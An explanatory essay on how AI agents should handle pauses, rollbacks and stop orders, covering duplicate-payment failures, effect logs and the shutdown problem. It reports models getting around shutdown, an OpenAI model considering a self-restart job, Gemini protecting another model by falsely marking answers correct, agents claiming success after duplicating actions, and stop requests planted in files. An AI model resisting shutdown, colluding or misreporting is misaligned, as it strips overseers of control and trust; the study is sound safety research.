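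For a model, the time between the end of its training data and its present use is much like a pause, and it needs a sensible prior for the length of that time. Suppose a model gives probability 0.05 to being in a test that shows it a 2026 date, and only 0.001 to being in ordinary use in 2026. On seeing such a date, it should be 98% confident that it is in a test. The arithmetic is right, but 0.001 is too low, because people use models only after the training data end, and often for a year or more. If the model gave ordinary use in 2026 a probability of 0.5, the chance of a test would be only 9%. Showing the first model a news article from 2026 may not help much, since a tester could have invented that too. This matters for safety because a model that mistakes real use for a test may behave differently.

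A model can sometimes reasonably doubt the date it is given, but it can still do its work. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) tested how changing the date in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, affected the test scores of Llama, Mistral, gpt-oss, Granite and SmolLM3 models. Only the Llama models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, mainly because they refused to answer. Llama's standard prompt states that the model's knowledge ends in December 2023 and then gives the current date. Setting the current date to 1941 lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by 18.8 percentage points. The loss disappeared when the researchers also moved the stated end of the model's knowledge back to 1900, so the contradiction between the two dates had caused it.

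Researchers at Google DeepMind traced Gemini's date confusion to fine-tuning, the stage after initial training in which a model learns from example responses. They measured the confusion with 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. They took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not been fine-tuned and trained it in two separate runs on the same 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model. One run used responses by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other used the responses from the Olmo data. Only the model trained on Gemini's responses showed the confusion, so the difference came from the responses.

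The researchers then singled out the prompts that mentioned dates, a small part of the data, and changed the responses to those prompts separately.

| Responses to prompts that mention dates | Responses to all other prompts | Date confusion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| None (prompts removed) | Gemini | Almost unchanged |

Gemini's responses to the date prompts were enough to produce the confusion, but removing those prompts barely reduced it. The researchers think this is because related behavior in Gemini's other responses also produces the confusion, though they don't know whether the model is learning a whole character or generalizing from milder examples. The second row of the table suggests that developers can do better than filtering by keeping the prompts that mention dates and replacing the responses with ones that accept the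 date.

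## What goes wrong when an agent is restored from a checkpoint, and what prevents it?

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint rewinds its memory, and sometimes its files, but doesn't undo payments or emails it sent after the checkpoint was saved. The agent resumes with notes that don't include them, so it can pay twice even if it handles dates perfectly.

### Repeated payments and spent approvals

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested whether a restored agent repeats a payment that is missing from its memory. They ran Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B and connected it to a simulated bank that could recognize a repeated transfer by its reference number. The checkpoint was saved after the agent had verified the details but before it paid. The agent paid again in all 10 trials in which the software restored this checkpoint after the payment, and in none of the 10 trials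 without restoration.

The bank's check failed because the agent wrote a slightly different request each time, with a new reference number, so the bank treated each one as a new transfer. Such checks rely on a program repeating its request exactly. A language model writes the request again, and even at settings meant to remove randomness, rounding differences in the hardware can change the wording. But the checkpoint also lacked the original reference number, and an ordinary program with that fault would also pay twice. Ten trials with one model can't show precisely how often this happens, but they make a true rate below about 70% unlikely.

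Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a used approval. Suppose the customer gives the agent a code that permits one payment. The agent uses it, and the operator then restores a checkpoint from just before the payment. The agent's memory again contains the code, with no sign that it has been used. In the experiments, a server that checked only whether a code was genuine accepted a used one in both trials. A server that kept a list of used codes rejected all of them.

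Zheng and colleagues also found at least 45 reports of such problems across 12 agent frameworks, with at least one for each framework. Developers described LangGraph tools that ran again on resumption, CrewAI agents that sent their emails twice, and repeated charges after a retry in n8n. Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit warns that rewinding cannot undo effects on outside services. None of the frameworks guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. The counts do not measure how often each framework fails, since popular software attracts more reports and some reports concern ordinary retries.

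### Why a better checkpoint is not enough

Saving more of the agent's state does not fully solve the problem. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, ran 347 benchmark tasks in each of five frameworks and restored a random checkpoint from each run. Most of the frameworks often failed to restore something that later work needed, such as the files the agent had been editing. E2B, which saves a whole machine with its memory and files, had no such gaps, but in 55 of its 347 runs, something outside the machine had changed in a way that mattered to the task.

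Changing when the agent saves does not help much either. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource, and interrupted each one between the action and the checkpoint that recorded it. Recovery went wrong in 90 of them when the agent acted before saving, because the restored agent had no record of the action and could repeat it. Recording the action first led to 93 failures, because the restored agent could skip something it had never done.

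Restoration can also bring back the fault that made it necessary. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough to recover 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. A restored agent therefore usually needs information that its checkpoint doesn't contain.

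### Clocks and event logs

A trusted clock removes the uncertainty about elapsed time if the harness also stored the time when the agent stopped. The signed time replies described earlier work for this if the agent chooses its nonce after resuming. The agent's notes should also contain dates. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on outside context. The most common was "now", which appeared 222 times.

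Elapsed time also affects how much the agent can learn by checking, because a payment request may still be in transit when the agent looks at the account and go through afterwards. Li (2026) studied this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* using requests that timed out, which leave an agent unsure whether an action went through, much as a restoration does. Six leading models, told to act exactly once, repeated only 0.5% of actions that had gone through without a reply, because they checked first. When the request was still in transit, the check didn't show it, and the models duplicated the action in 56% of cases.

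Suppose the travel agent thinks there is a probability *p* that its payment request will go through at some point, and let S(t) be the probability that a successful request takes longer than t. If the agent checks the account at time t and finds no payment, its credence that the payment is still coming should be

P(still coming | nothing at t) = p S(t) / (p S(t) + 1 − p)

In some of Li's tests, the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the travel agent starts out 50% confident that its payment request will go through, seeing an empty account after one minute lowers its confidence that the payment is still coming to only 48%. An empty account after an hour lowers it to 12%, and after two hours to 0%. So an agent restored seconds after a crash should treat an empty account as weak evidence that the payment isn't coming, while one resumed after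 a month can rely on that evidence. Li proved that if the delay has no known limit, no method based on checking alone can both finish every task and avoid every duplicate.

An agent can learn what it missed from an event log. The harness records the bank's replies, the customer's messages and fare changes in a numbered list outside the checkpoint, and the checkpoint stores the number of the last entry the agent read. When the agent resumes, it reads every entry after that number. This also works after a rollback, because the stored number goes back along with the agent's memory, so the agent rereads exactly the entries it has lost. A jump from entry 211 to entry 213 would show that an entry is missing, but the agent can't learn from the log about events that were never recorded.

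### Counters and generation numbers

A restart counter must not go back when the operator restores the agent from a checkpoint. *CRISP* (2024) describes hardware counters that can only go up, although some are slow and wear out quickly. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) explains how to detect a rollback by storing the counter's value with the saved state as a version number. If the counter is at 17 and the restored state has version 14, the state is out of date. This method fails if the operator moves the agent to a new machine and cannot move the counter with it.

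A change in the generation number described earlier, which some virtual machines provide, can also mean that the machine has been copied. The harness should then discard any credential or supposedly unique identifier from the checkpoint and obtain a new one, because another machine may be using the old one.

### Leases and fencing tokens

A lease is a permission that expires at a set time. Suppose the travel agent has a ten-minute lease to pay from the customer's account. If the agent stops responding, the operator can wait ten minutes and give the task to a second agent. This is safe only if the first agent notices when it resumes that its lease has expired, which it can't do without a clock. Even with a clock, it might check the lease just before a pause and send the payment just after.

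A fencing token moves the check to the bank. It is a number that increases each time the operator gives someone the right to pay, so the first agent might have token 7 and its replacement token 8. Once the bank has a record of token 8, it refuses payments that carry token 7, whatever the sender believes about its authority. The operator should therefore register the new token with the bank immediately, or a payment with token 7 could still get in first. (Who should be able to renew an agent's authority is a separate question.)

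The second agent cannot tell from its new token what the first agent did. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) uses such tokens to block earlier holders, but never as evidence that an earlier holder's action did not happen. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, the first agent's request may still be on its way when the second takes over.

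Approvals need a lasting record for the same reason. In the scheme from *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), a ledger links each approved action to the user's confirmation and a validity period. If a restored agent requests the approval again, it gets the existing record and no new allowance. In a follow-up to their experiments, Zheng and colleagues prove that even a complete list of requests and approvals is not enough to decide whether a restoration is safe. The software must also know which action each request refers to, because a restored request to "approve purchase 42" could otherwise refer to either the old purchase or a new one.

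### Effect logs

An effect log, kept outside the checkpoint, records what the agent has done to the outside world. Before sending a payment, the harness logs it with a unique key, called an idempotency key. It then sends the key with the payment request and logs the result. A bank that supports such keys executes the payment for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. If the restored agent finds a logged payment without a result, it can resend the request with the same key without paying twice, whether the crash came before or after the payment.

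When Li changed the simulated services so that all of them accepted keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents repeated a delayed request with its original key 432 times, and none of these repeats caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the second attempt, for example by adding "retry1" to it. It is safer for the harness to choose and attach the key. The harness should also write the log, because agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

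The harness must store the key rather than recompute it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses a key computed from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the current time period. After a pause the time period would be different, and after a rollback the content might be worded differently, so a recomputed key would not match the original.

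Services keep keys for only a limited time. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) recognizes repeated requests for 24 hours by default, and *RetryBench* (2026) notes that the guarantee from Stripe, a payments company, depends on how long it keeps keys and on whether the repeated request has the same details. An agent therefore needs to know how long it was stopped to decide whether to rely on the key or the account check. A minute after a crash, an empty account is weak evidence that the request failed, but the key is still valid. The account check is reliable a month later, when the key may have expired.

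Some services don't accept keys that would let them recognize a repeated request. An agent that loses a confirmation from one of them has to check whether the action went through, wait, or ask a person before retrying. In *UndoBench* (2026), agents that blindly retried after losing a confirmation duplicated the action in all 400 trials where the receiving side had no way to recognize a repeat.

Zheng and colleagues proposed an effect log that would handle reworded requests. A second language model would compare each request from a restored agent with the logged ones. If the intent was the same, the software would return the recorded result without repeating the action. If the recipient or another important detail had changed, it would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. It would also warn the agent about spent credentials. The researchers had not implemented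 this defense when they published it, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request.

### Three recovery systems

According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), rollback is the rarest capability among agents with lasting memory, and undoing effects on outside services is rarer still. Three recent systems that deal with rollback differ greatly in what a resumed agent learns from them.

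*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to go back, choose a checkpoint, and write a summary of what it has learned, such as which ideas failed. The software then restores the conversation and the workspace files and adds the summary. On 82 engineering tasks, with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, this worked better than carrying on or restarting from the beginning with notes. The software does not undo network requests or calls to outside services, so if the travel agent's summary left out a payment, the resumed agent would not know about it. A summary suits engineering work, where most of the damage is in the files, but it is a poor substitute for an effect log.

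In *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a program separate from the agent chooses which checkpoint to restore. Their example is a scheduling assistant that finds a free time and sends out invitations before anyone discovers that the calendar data were out of date. If only the search were rewound, people would still have invitations to a time that the new search might not choose. DART does not rewind a step once completed later work depends on its result, and reruns the whole task instead. The agent doesn't need to be told anything for this protection to work, but people have to specify in advance where each step ends and which effects can be reversed. Yang and colleagues treat a full rerun as safe, though it would send the invitations a second time unless something outside the agent prevented this.

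*ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether an agent's memory is the latest version before each round of planning. The system computes a digital fingerprint of the agent's memory and tool descriptions and compares it with the last entry in a ledger on other machines. If they differ, the agent does not run. In one test, Jin and colleagues restored an old memory file that named a reviewing service the organization no longer approved. The unprotected agent sent confidential material to that service in all ten trials, and the protected agent in none. Five other defenses failed this test in most or all trials. Jin and colleagues explain that restoring an old memory also restores any signature or version stored with it, so the two still match. For a deliberate rollback, the system closes the old ledger and opens a new one, so nobody can resume a session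 under the old one.

An agent that passes this check knows that its memory is current, but not that the world is unchanged. The travel agent would pass after a clean pause of a month. It could also pass after a crash that erased its memory of a payment. The system runs the agent's tools before it adds the new state to the ledger, so if the crash came between those two steps, the memory without the payment would still match the last entry. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that AgentRewind and several other recent systems do not remove the need to find out what has already happened at outside services.

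### A resumption record for the travel agent

A harness could combine these remedies in a short record that the agent reads first. Suppose the operator stops the travel agent at 3 pm on Monday, 1 June, and resumes it at 4 pm. The agent books a taxi and then crashes. On Wednesday morning, the operator restores it from the 3 pm checkpoint. The operator's server writes and signs the record below, and the harness checks the signature before passing the text to the model.

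| Entry | Question it answers | If it is missing | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint saved 1 June, 15:00; time now 3 June, 09:00 | How old are the agent's notes? | The agent has to estimate the time from other clues | It may rely on an offer that has lapsed |
| Rollback; second start from this checkpoint | Has the agent acted since its notes end? Could it be in a loop? | It cannot tell a rollback from a clean pause | "First start" would hide the earlier run |
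| No other copy running at 09:00 | Could another copy send the payment? | It has to allow for copies | Two copies may act at once |
| Payment token 8, valid until 10:00 | May this copy pay? | It should not pay | The bank refuses the payment, if it checks tokens |
| Fare payment, key F1, sent 1 June, 14:58, no reply; taxi, key T1, booked 1 June, 16:10 | What has the agent already done? | It may book a second taxi | A false "paid" could leave the customer without a ticket |
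| Events 212 and 213, none missing: fare hold lapsed, 1 June, 16:50; customer asked for news, 2 June, 19:30 | What happened in the meantime? | It has to search, and may miss something | It acts on events that never happened |
| Server's signature on the record and on a number chosen after this start | Did the operator's server write this record for this start? | The other entries are no more reliable than any unsigned text | A forger could have invented every entry |

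The agent learns from this record that it should not book another taxi, but it still doesn't know whether the fare payment went through. The notes are 42 hours old, so the bank may no longer have key F1 on file, and the agent should check the account before it sends anything. If the account shows no payment, the request almost certainly failed. The fare hold has lapsed too, so the agent needs a new quote and a new key for the new purchase. The agent also can't tell from the record whether the customer still wants to go to Lisbon. She seemed interested on Tuesday evening, but nobody had answered her by Wednesday morning, and she may have booked the trip herself.

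## Which ways of updating keep it open to correction?

A complete resumption record gives the travel agent accurate beliefs, but an agent can use them to get around its operator. If it knows that a fare hold is about to lapse and that some pauses last a month, it has a reason to delay a pause until it has paid the fare. An agent is corrigible if it lets those responsible for it stop, correct or change it, and does not resist or steer them. Good methods for estimating time do not make an agent corrigible, and some give it better reasons to resist.

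### The shutdown problem

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Nate Soares and colleagues, who posed the problem in 2015, also wanted a corrigible agent to repair broken safety measures and not deceive its programmers. Thornley proves three theorems that show why even the shutdown problem alone is hard.

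In the first, an agent can leave the button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability g. It can also interfere, which lowers that probability to f or raises it to h. If we put numbers on what the agent expects from running and from stopping, it gains this much by making a press less likely:

(g − f) × (V_run − V_stop)

The gain is positive whenever the agent prefers to keep running. Thornley's proof doesn't need numerical values, but it does assume, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, wants a higher chance of getting what it prefers, and has no objection to interfering with the button in itself. Under these conditions, the agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers to keep running, and to cause it if it prefers to stop.

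The second theorem shows that an agent would rarely be indifferent between a shorter and a longer working life if its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between 0 and 5 of them in either a short or a long life. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent always prefers more facts in a life of a given length, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of those pairs, because adding one fact to either side breaks a tie.

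The third theorem shows that a patient agent, one that will accept less now for more later, will in some cases also accept less now to influence whether someone presses the button later. More patient agents will give up more for that influence. Most useful work requires some patience, so designers can't avoid the problem by building agents that never plan ahead.

### When the stop is temporary

Work on this problem usually treats a stop as final. *Human Control* (2023) focuses on a single shutdown instruction, partly because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. But a paused agent will run again and can prepare for the next pause.

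The theorems still apply if V_stop includes the value the agent expects after it resumes. If a pause doesn't reduce the value the agent expects, V_run and V_stop are equal and it has no motive to interfere. But with many goals, a pause does reduce that value. Suppose the agent could earn a reward of 100 today, and its goal discounts rewards by 1% per calendar day. A 30-day pause would reduce the reward's present value to 100 × 0.99³⁰, or about 74.

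The agent then resists more strongly when it expects a longer pause. If it assigns probability 0.7 to a pause of an hour and 0.3 to one of 30 days, it values the pause at about 92 and would give up as much as 8 to avoid it. If it knows it is about to wait for someone's approval, and three quarters of such waits last a month, it would give up almost 20.

Discounting by running time instead leaves the reward at 100, since the agent doesn't run during the pause. This removes one motive to avoid the pause but creates a motive to seek it. If the reward will arrive on 1 July whatever the agent does, the agent values it at 74 if it runs and waits for 30 days, but at 100 if it spends those days in storage. By the first theorem, it would try to cause the pause. Under either way of discounting, the agent still loses out if it misses a fixed deadline, such as the end of the fare hold.

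Patience also has a different effect when the stop is temporary. The next table shows how much present value an agent would lose if it expected a reward of 100 after a year of further work and a pause only delayed that reward.

| Discount per calendar day | Loss from a permanent stop | Loss from a 30-day pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.1% | 69.4 | 2.1 |
| None | 100 | 0 |

A perfectly patient agent has the strongest motive to avoid a permanent stop, but no motive to avoid a delay that changes nothing else. Thornley's third theorem is therefore less worrying for pauses, provided the agent believes that it will resume and that its work won't lose value in the meantime.

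An order to stop can also change what the agent wants. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares this to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The order is evidence that continuing may do harm, so an agent that cares about harm may then prefer to stop. Thorstad's point is about catastrophes and emphatic orders, and routine pauses are much weaker evidence. Suppose 2% of the agent's plans would do serious harm, and its operator stops 80% of these and 5% of the harmless ones. A stop order then raises the agent's estimate of the probability that its plan is harmful from 2% to 25%. If the operator also pauses agents for maintenance and approvals, and so stops half of all harmless plans, the same order raises the estimate only to 3%.

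This kind of deference also depends on the agent trusting the person. Casper (2020) notes in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that the best-known proof of it, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, assumes the agent has a correct model of what it might be rewarded for. Deference also becomes unreliable if the agent thinks people sometimes press the button by mistake.

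### Learning that ignores interruptions

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed safely interruptible agents in 2016 because they were concerned that an agent that learns from rewards might learn to avoid situations where people interrupt it. Suppose the agent reaches a step where continuing is worth 10, but half the time its operator forces it to wait, which is worth 0. An agent using Sarsa, a standard learning method, learns from the action that actually follows, so it comes to value that step at 5 and avoid it. An agent using Q-learning, another standard method, learns from the best available action, so it still values the step at 10. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa can be made so with a small change.

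*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that the method treats an interruption as a change in the agent's own action, not as something the environment does to it. Whether a pause fits that description depends on what the harness records. Suppose the travel agent sends a payment, its operator pauses it for a month, and the first thing it reads afterwards is that the fare hold has lapsed. If the log records a forced wait, Q-learning attributes the loss to waiting, and its estimates for other actions stay the same. If the log shows no gap, the loss seems to follow from sending the payment. An agent trained on many such logs could learn not to send payments at times when operators tend to pause it. A line announcing the resumption therefore helps prevent this mistaken learning, as well as mistaken beliefs about elapsed time.

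Frequent interruptions leave the agent too little experience of acting normally, so Orseau and Armstrong propose interrupting it at random, with a probability that approaches 1 over time. A further limitation, according to Casper, is that this rules out interruptions on a fixed schedule during training, such as a nightly maintenance pause.

### Compensation for being stopped

Armstrong's other proposal, utility indifference, adds a correction to the agent's goal that makes up for whatever the agent would lose by stopping. If the uninterrupted trip is worth 100 and the paused one 74, the correction is 26, so the agent has nothing to gain by avoiding the pause.

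The correction term has to change with the agent's beliefs. With its original credences of 0.7 and 0.3, the right term is about 8. If designers fix the term at 8 and the agent then learns that its operator is leaving for a month, the pause is worth 74 + 8 = 82 and the agent has a motive to prevent it. If it learns that the pause will last an hour, the pause is worth 108 and the agent has a motive to cause it. Evidence about time would therefore make this agent harder to correct unless the software recalculated the term whenever new evidence arrived.

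Even a perfectly calculated correction removes the agent's reason to prepare for a pause. Suppose the agent can write notes for its own resumption, which takes 1 unit of effort. A paused trip is worth 74 with notes, before subtracting that effort, and 40 without them. The correction raises the value of a paused trip to that of an uninterrupted one, which is 99 if the agent writes the notes and 100 if it doesn't. So it won't write them. It plans as if no one will ever pause it, which is a problem if people pause it regularly. Thornley says that utility indifference shows some promise but that Soares and colleagues found several ways in which such agents fail to be shutdownable.

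### Preferences only between histories of the same length

Thornley's own proposal is to give the agent incomplete preferences. The agent may prefer one possible history to another only if both last equally long before shutdown. Among ten-step histories, it prefers those in which it does better, but it has no preference between any ten-step history and any twenty-step one, however good or bad they are. Unlike exact indifference, this lack of preference remains when either history is made slightly better. Thornley argues that such an agent won't sacrifice anything to change how long it is likely to run, and resisting shutdown nearly always requires some sacrifice.

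Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way in small grid-like worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to prolong the game. As Thorstad explains, the training reduces an agent's reward for choosing the same length too often. It aims for a high score on

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(length = l) × log₂ Pr(length = l)

which is greatest when the agent makes every available length equally likely. The agents came close to the best possible score, and also collected nearly as many coins as they could in whatever time they had.

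Whether this would help with pauses depends on what counts as length. In Thornley's framework, each action begins a new timestep, so a month in storage adds no length. The paused and unpaused histories are then equally long, and the agent is free to prefer the unpaused one. Thornley has defended the proposal by noting that a robot of this kind would still wait for cars to pass, because a collision isn't a shutdown signal. The same reasoning applies to a pause that the designers don't define as a shutdown, so the agent could give something up to avoid it.

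| What designers count as length | Would the agent pay to avoid a pause? | Would it write notes for its resumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions before the final shutdown | Possibly | Yes |
| Calendar days before the final shutdown | Possibly, if the shutdown date stays the same | Yes |
| Actions before the first stop of any kind | No | No, because the history ends there |
| The whole schedule of stops and restarts | No | Yes, if paused schedules have enough weight |

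The last row extends Thornley's idea, and nobody appears to have tested it. The agent would compare only histories with the same pauses at the same times, so it could prefer to handle each pause well but couldn't prefer fewer pauses. By writing notes, it would gain 33 in the paused history from the earlier example and lose 1 in the unpaused one. It would therefore write notes if designers gave the two schedules equal weight.

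Thorstad's objection to the original proposal applies here too. A longer life is often more useful, and an agent that ignores this can lose any number of coins by ending the game early half the time. Similarly, an agent with no preference about pauses wouldn't use any resources to shorten one, not even to send the approver a polite reminder. It would also plan as if its conduct had no effect on when people stop it, so the prospect of a pause would not deter it from behaving badly.

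### Tests on current models

Researchers who test whether models accept a stop rarely specify how long it will last. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded software work and tested seven models 63,000 times. A model could stop, postpone the stop, refuse, or first check whether the request carried the trusted operator's signature. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7%, on the second set. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

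Models complied most often with the message that someone had cancelled the task. This fits the first theorem, because finishing a cancelled task gains nothing. In the message closest to a pause, an urgent incident was preempting the task. Models that didn't comply with it usually questioned whether it was genuine, while those that ignored a scheduled shutdown usually put the task first. None of the six messages specified whether the model would run again, so the results can't show how much knowing that a stop is temporary would affect compliance.

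Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Schlatter's team also found more resistance when they told models that they would never run again. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them that a more capable system would replace them. That message included a reason for the shutdown as well as bad news about the future, so the two findings don't directly conflict. Neither team promised the models that they would resume later with their notes intact, which would be the most useful comparison for pauses.

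*得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports an incident inside OpenAI that came closer to pause and resumption. A model working as a researcher's assistant read in a chat that a system update would shut it down. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, but instead saved handoff notes, warned the researcher and asked for a missing access key. After receiving the key, it moved itself to the new environment. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not consider this misaligned, but said that a model that plans for its own shutdown could make other incidents more serious.

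Definitions of shutdown resistance have to separate writing handoff notes, which helps the operator, from setting up a restart job, which takes the decision to resume away from the operator. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) groups pauses with deletion and retirement, and counts a model as resisting if it seeks backups or copies of itself, but not if it cooperates with a handover. But an operator resumes a paused agent from a stored copy, so a request to save one is weaker evidence of resistance before a pause than before a deletion.

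*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found two studies on self-preservation and judged them consistent but weak. Both used dramatic scenarios, and neither tested slow or preventive forms of resistance.

### Four rules for a resumed agent

Besides shaping what an agent wants, designers can restrict what it does when it resumes. Under one natural rule, permissions lapse when the agent can't tell how much time has passed, but stop orders stay in force. If the customer allowed the agent to pay within two hours, it should ask again before paying. If she told it not to pay until she called, it should still wait after a month. Most mistakes under this rule are delays, which are usually easier to fix than an unwanted payment.

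The rule fails when waiting is harmful. An order to hold all payments because of suspected fraud can leave a traveler stranded weeks after the bank has cleared the account. The rule also needs a way to end a stop. A stop should end when the operator has reviewed the plan and resumes the agent, but not when the agent restarts automatically after a crash. A rollback can erase a stop order from the agent's memory, just as it can restore an approval that has already been used, so the harness has to keep stop orders outside the checkpoint.

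A second rule is to weigh an operator's statements about time as evidence and, when in doubt, to ask instead of acting alone. A model that rejects today's date can easily confuse whether a statement is true with whether the speaker has the authority to stop the model. This rule separates the two questions, so an agent may think its operator has the date wrong and still accept the operator's order to stop.

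Asking can become a way of stalling. In the developer sessions that Biyani and colleagues used, 61% of the responses that failed to comply came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was valid. So the agent should stop first and ask afterwards. But if it does this without signatures, anyone who can put text in front of it can stop it. When the researchers hid stop requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Grok 4.6 obeyed 15. Fable 5 obeyed only one, but without signatures it also failed to comply with 23% of genuine requests on the second set of coding tasks.

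The agent's conduct also shouldn't depend on whether it suspects a test. Otherwise its credences about copies and repeated runs would decide how well it behaves. In the earlier example of a prompt that testers may have run a thousand times, a thirder is 99.9% confident of being in a test and a halfer only 50%. If misbehaving would gain the agent G outside a test and cost it L inside one, and its credence in a test is s, it gains on average by misbehaving when

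(1 − s) × G > s × L

The halfer would misbehave whenever G is larger than L, and the thirder only if G is more than 999 times as large.

Casper suggests using this suspicion as a safeguard, since an agent has a reason to behave if it thinks it is in a simulation whose operators will switch it off for misconduct. But Casper says that the belief would fade if no one ever intervened, and that an agent with an unlimited goal might accept the risk. In the formula, a large enough G outweighs any credence short of certainty.

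Tests can't easily confirm that an agent follows a rule of equal conduct, because an agent that behaves well only in tests will also pass them. Realistic tests help somewhat. Two other models scored how likely each of Biyani and colleagues' transcripts was to come from an evaluation. The developer sessions averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for genuine use, while the two sets of coding tasks averaged 0.95 and 0.98.

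Finally, the agent's behavior shouldn't depend on how many copies of it someone threatens or promises to run. Dr. Evil gave in to a credible threat against his duplicate, but an agent that counts copies can also give in to a threat it hardly believes. Suppose a stranger says that a million copies of the agent are running in exactly its present state, and that each will suffer some loss unless the agent ignores its operator's stop order. The agent initially gives this a probability of 0.001. A thirder's credence that the copies exist rises to 0.999. A halfer's stays at 0.001, but if it counts all the linked choices it is no safer, because it multiplies that small probability by a million losses. Both kinds of agent that handled repeated payments best are therefore open to this threat.

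But the agent sometimes has good reason to consider how many copies of it there are. If the operator says that nine other copies are about to send the same payment, the agent should hold back. The rule therefore has to distinguish information from pressure, which is difficult because a stranger can phrase a threat as a warning. The rule is easier to apply if it covers only stop orders and permissions. No claim about copies should cancel a stop order or give the agent permission to act, though it may still give the agent a reason to do less.

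### Should safety depend on credences?

An agent told to act on what is probably true will behave differently as a halfer than as a thirder. The next table uses the probabilities from earlier examples, with self-sampling in place of the halfer rule where there are forks. Neither Thornley nor Casper derives corrigibility from either rule, so the last column is an inference from the formulas.

| Situation | Halfer's credence | Thirder's credence | Which is more likely to comply or hold back? |
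|---|---|---|---|
| The agent should call for help if it is in a crash loop | Loop: 0.01 | Loop: 0.99 | Thirder |
| The operator orders only the original to stop | Original: 0.55 | Original: 0.18 | Halfer |
| The operator orders only the forks to stop | Fork: 0.45 | Fork: 0.82 | Thirder |
| A stranger makes an unlikely threat about a million copies | Copies exist: 0.001 | Copies exist: 0.999 | Halfer, if it counts one choice |

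Neither rule is safer in general, because changing only which copy the order names reverses the answer. Designers could try to train an agent to follow either rule. Casper suggests that rewarding correct guesses once per experiment would encourage halfer reasoning, while rewarding them at every awakening would encourage thirder reasoning. Casper also proposes deliberately leaving a flaw of this kind in a capable system, such as a causal halfer's vulnerability to Dutch books, so that people could exploit it if they had to.

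Casper requires that such a flaw rarely cause harm in ordinary use. A system that never faces a Sleeping Beauty problem may meet that requirement, but crashes and restarts create such problems in an agent's daily work. A causal halfer in a crash loop, for example, can make expensive duplicate payments. Anyone else who discovered the flaw could exploit it.

Distorting the agent's beliefs about time would backfire in a similar way. An agent convinced that every pause lasts an hour would have almost no motive to resist one. But it would also trust its old hotel booking and buy the nonrefundable ticket without checking.

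It is better to leave credences accurate and put the safeguards in the policy. Choosing a policy in advance isn't enough, because an agent that maximizes its expected reward in advance may choose a policy of resisting pauses. Designers have to exclude such policies first and let the agent choose the best of the rest. Information sets give them a way to do this that doesn't depend on how the agent weighs its copies:

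- Act on a permission only if it is valid at every point in the information set.
- Obey a stop order if it is in force at any point in the information set.

Halfers and thirders would obey these two conditions in the same way, because they agree on which points are possible and disagree only about how much weight each should get. If the operator orders only the original to stop, every copy that can't rule out being the original stops. With a signed record that shows which copy each one is, those that aren't the original can carry on.

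Taken literally, the conditions would paralyze the agent, since it can almost never rule out a lost message or a forged signature. Designers have to decide which possibilities count, and that again involves judging what is probable. The conditions also apply only to orders that already exist. An agent could satisfy both conditions and still talk its operator out of ever issuing a stop order, and Biyani and colleagues point out that such an agent would get a perfect score on their test. The problem is even harder when several agents work together. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro, which had not itself been ordered to stop, marked another model's wrong answers as correct to keep that model from being shut down for a low score.
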